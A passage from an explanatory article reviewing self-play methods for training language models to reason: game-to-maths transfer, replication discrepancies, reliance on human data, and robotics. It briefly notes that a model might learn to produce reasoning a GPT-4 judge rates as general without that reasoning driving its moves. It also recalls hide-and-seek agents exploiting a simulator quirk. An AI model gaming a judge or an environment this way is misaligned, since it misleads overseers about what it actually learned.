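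These results are consistent with SPIRAL's finding that live self-play beats imitation. SPIRAL started both methods from the same model, which had not been trained on games. GAMESMITH started self-play from a model that had already learned a lot from the recorded games, so it had less left to gain. If a stronger model is available, recording its reasoning seems the cheaper first step. This method can't help the strongest model available, because there is no better model to copy.

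Game-playing programs might be able to teach language models to reason. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained board-game programs by self-play and recorded how they searched for moves. They turned each record into a written explanation of the best move, an alternative and a likely reply, and checked the explanation by replaying the moves. A language model trained on these explanations, without playing any games itself, improved its average score on six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6.

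In this case, self-play by one system produced the fixed dataset for another. The game programs can play better than people, so human skill doesn't limit the quality of the moves in the dataset. But these programs can't do mathematics, so the gains still depend on how well reasoning about board games carries over.

### Do skills learned in games transfer?

A model can win a game without learning reasoning that works elsewhere. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, point out that a model might win at poker by learning that a king beats a queen, or by learning to list the possible cases and calculate the average result of each. Only the second skill is useful in mathematics, but a reward for winning reinforces both equally.

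To look for signs of transfer from games to mathematics, SPIRAL used GPT-4.1 to classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the trained model divided a problem into cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. The similar rates of dividing problems into cases don't prove that the model learned the habit from games, since the technique is common in mathematics.

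When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's published code, the trained model solved 45% of the problems in AMC-23, a mathematics competition, compared with 50% for the base model. SPIRAL had reported an increase from 42.4% to 61.6%. The test has only 40 problems, so the fall from 50% to 45% is a difference of two problems and could easily be due to chance. The gap between 45% and 61.6% is harder to attribute to chance, although the two studies used different hardware and test procedures.

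Even before self-play training, the same model's scores vary between studies. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 73.4% on the mathematics test MATH-500 in the SPIRAL study and 63.2% in the GAMESMITH study. That difference is larger than many of the gains these studies attribute to self-play, so comparisons within a study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

STRATAGEM tries to reward reasoning that transfers. GPT-4 rates how general the reasoning in a game is (φ, from 0 to 1) and whether it deepens and adapts during the game (ψ, from −1 to 1). The size of the update then depends on

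φ · A + 0.2 · ψ

where A is the ordinary advantage from winning or losing. The resulting model solved 60% of the AMC-23 problems. On another competition, AIME 2024, its score doubled from 10% to 20%, which means six problems out of 30 instead of three.

The first term, φ, gives full weight to the result of a game played with general reasoning and no weight to the result of one played with game-specific reasoning. This applies to losses as well as wins, so if both kinds of reasoning win half their games, φ gives neither an advantage. It mainly determines which games the model learns from, and only ψ rewards good reasoning directly. Removing ψ lowered the scores on eight of the nine tests.

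The ratings also stop the rewards from adding up to zero, because both players can earn a high ψ in the same game. And they bring back the problem of an unreliable judge. With enough training, a model might learn to write reasoning that GPT-4 rates as general, whether or not that reasoning determined its move.

MARSHAL's evidence for transfer is mixed. Its largest reported gain, 10 points on AIME 2024 when several copies of the model worked together, amounts to three problems. Averaged over seven tests, the model trained on all three games gained about 3 points in a cooperative system and 3.5 in a debate system. Working alone, it gained only 2 points and did slightly worse than a SPIRAL-trained model. Yuan and colleagues suggest that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for teamwork. But in the cooperative system, the model trained only on poker, a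 competitive game, had the same average as the one trained only on Hanabi, a cooperative game.

### Can self-play replace human data?

Liu and colleagues write in *SPADE* that high-quality human text is finite, and that progress increasingly depends on environments in which a model can practise. They cite reports that major AI companies have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on such environments. They also cite David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, for the idea that models can learn from their own experience. AlphaGo Zero did this in Go, becoming stronger than its predecessor without training on any human games.

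AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters, whereas all of the language models in these experiments had already learned from enormous amounts of human text. At many points, the experiments also relied on other models trained on human text, such as GPT-5, which wrote GAMESMITH's games, and GPT-4, which rated STRATAGEM's reasoning. SPADE's designer relied on existing documents. Self-play replaced mainly the human-written problems and solutions used in post-training.

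That could still be very useful, because such problems are expensive to write. But it doesn't show that self-play could replace the text from which a model first learns language and facts. Agents that only talked to copies of themselves would have no reason to develop English, as the work on Diplomacy suggests. They also couldn't work out the boiling point of ethanol or the date of a treaty by playing games, unless their simulator already contained them.

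Another objection is that most real tasks lack the accurate simulator and clear winner that self-play requires. When an employer and an employee negotiate a contract, both also usually want an agreement, so the task isn't zero-sum. A developer could remove these difficulties by having copies of the model play both parties and declaring the one with the better terms the winner. But the model would then learn to beat copies of itself in a zero-sum game, which differs from the negotiations that real employers and employees have.

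Mathematics and programming suit self-play better, but ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers already works there without an opponent. Self-play contributes new problems at the right level of difficulty, so training like SPADE's is more relevant in these fields than a contest with a winner and a loser.

It is also unclear how far the present methods will scale. SPIRAL's games are very simple, and Liu and colleagues report that the gains began to level off with longer training. They call it an open question whether the approach would work in more complex settings with rare rewards, such as the video game Minecraft or realistic robot simulations.

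### Robots

Robots that learn by self-play have to train mostly in simulation. The Generals.io agent trained on 260 billion steps. A single robot making 50 decisions per second would need about 165 years of continuous operation to gather that much experience. A simulator can run thousands of robots at once, but it only approximates friction, collisions and worn motors. A robot that relied on a quirk of the simulator, as the hide-and-seek agents did when they rode on boxes, might fall over in the real world.

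Self-play suits competitive robot tasks, such as soccer or one drone chasing another, better than most other robot work. One side's gain is the other's loss, and a camera or other sensor can detect a goal or a capture. But soccer is zero-sum only between the teams. Teammates have to cooperate, and players from separate training runs may have incompatible habits about who goes for the ball, much like the Overcooked agents.

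Human data can help a robot get started, as human games did for the first Generals.io agent. A robot that moves its joints at random will probably fall over long before it scores a goal. If it first learns to stand, run and kick by imitating recorded human movements, self-play can then teach it when to use these skills.

Most jobs people want robots to do, such as loading a dishwasher, involve no opponent. A proposer could still generate kitchens with unusual dishes and awkward cupboards, and make them harder as the robot improved. But making those kitchens realistic would require data about real ones.
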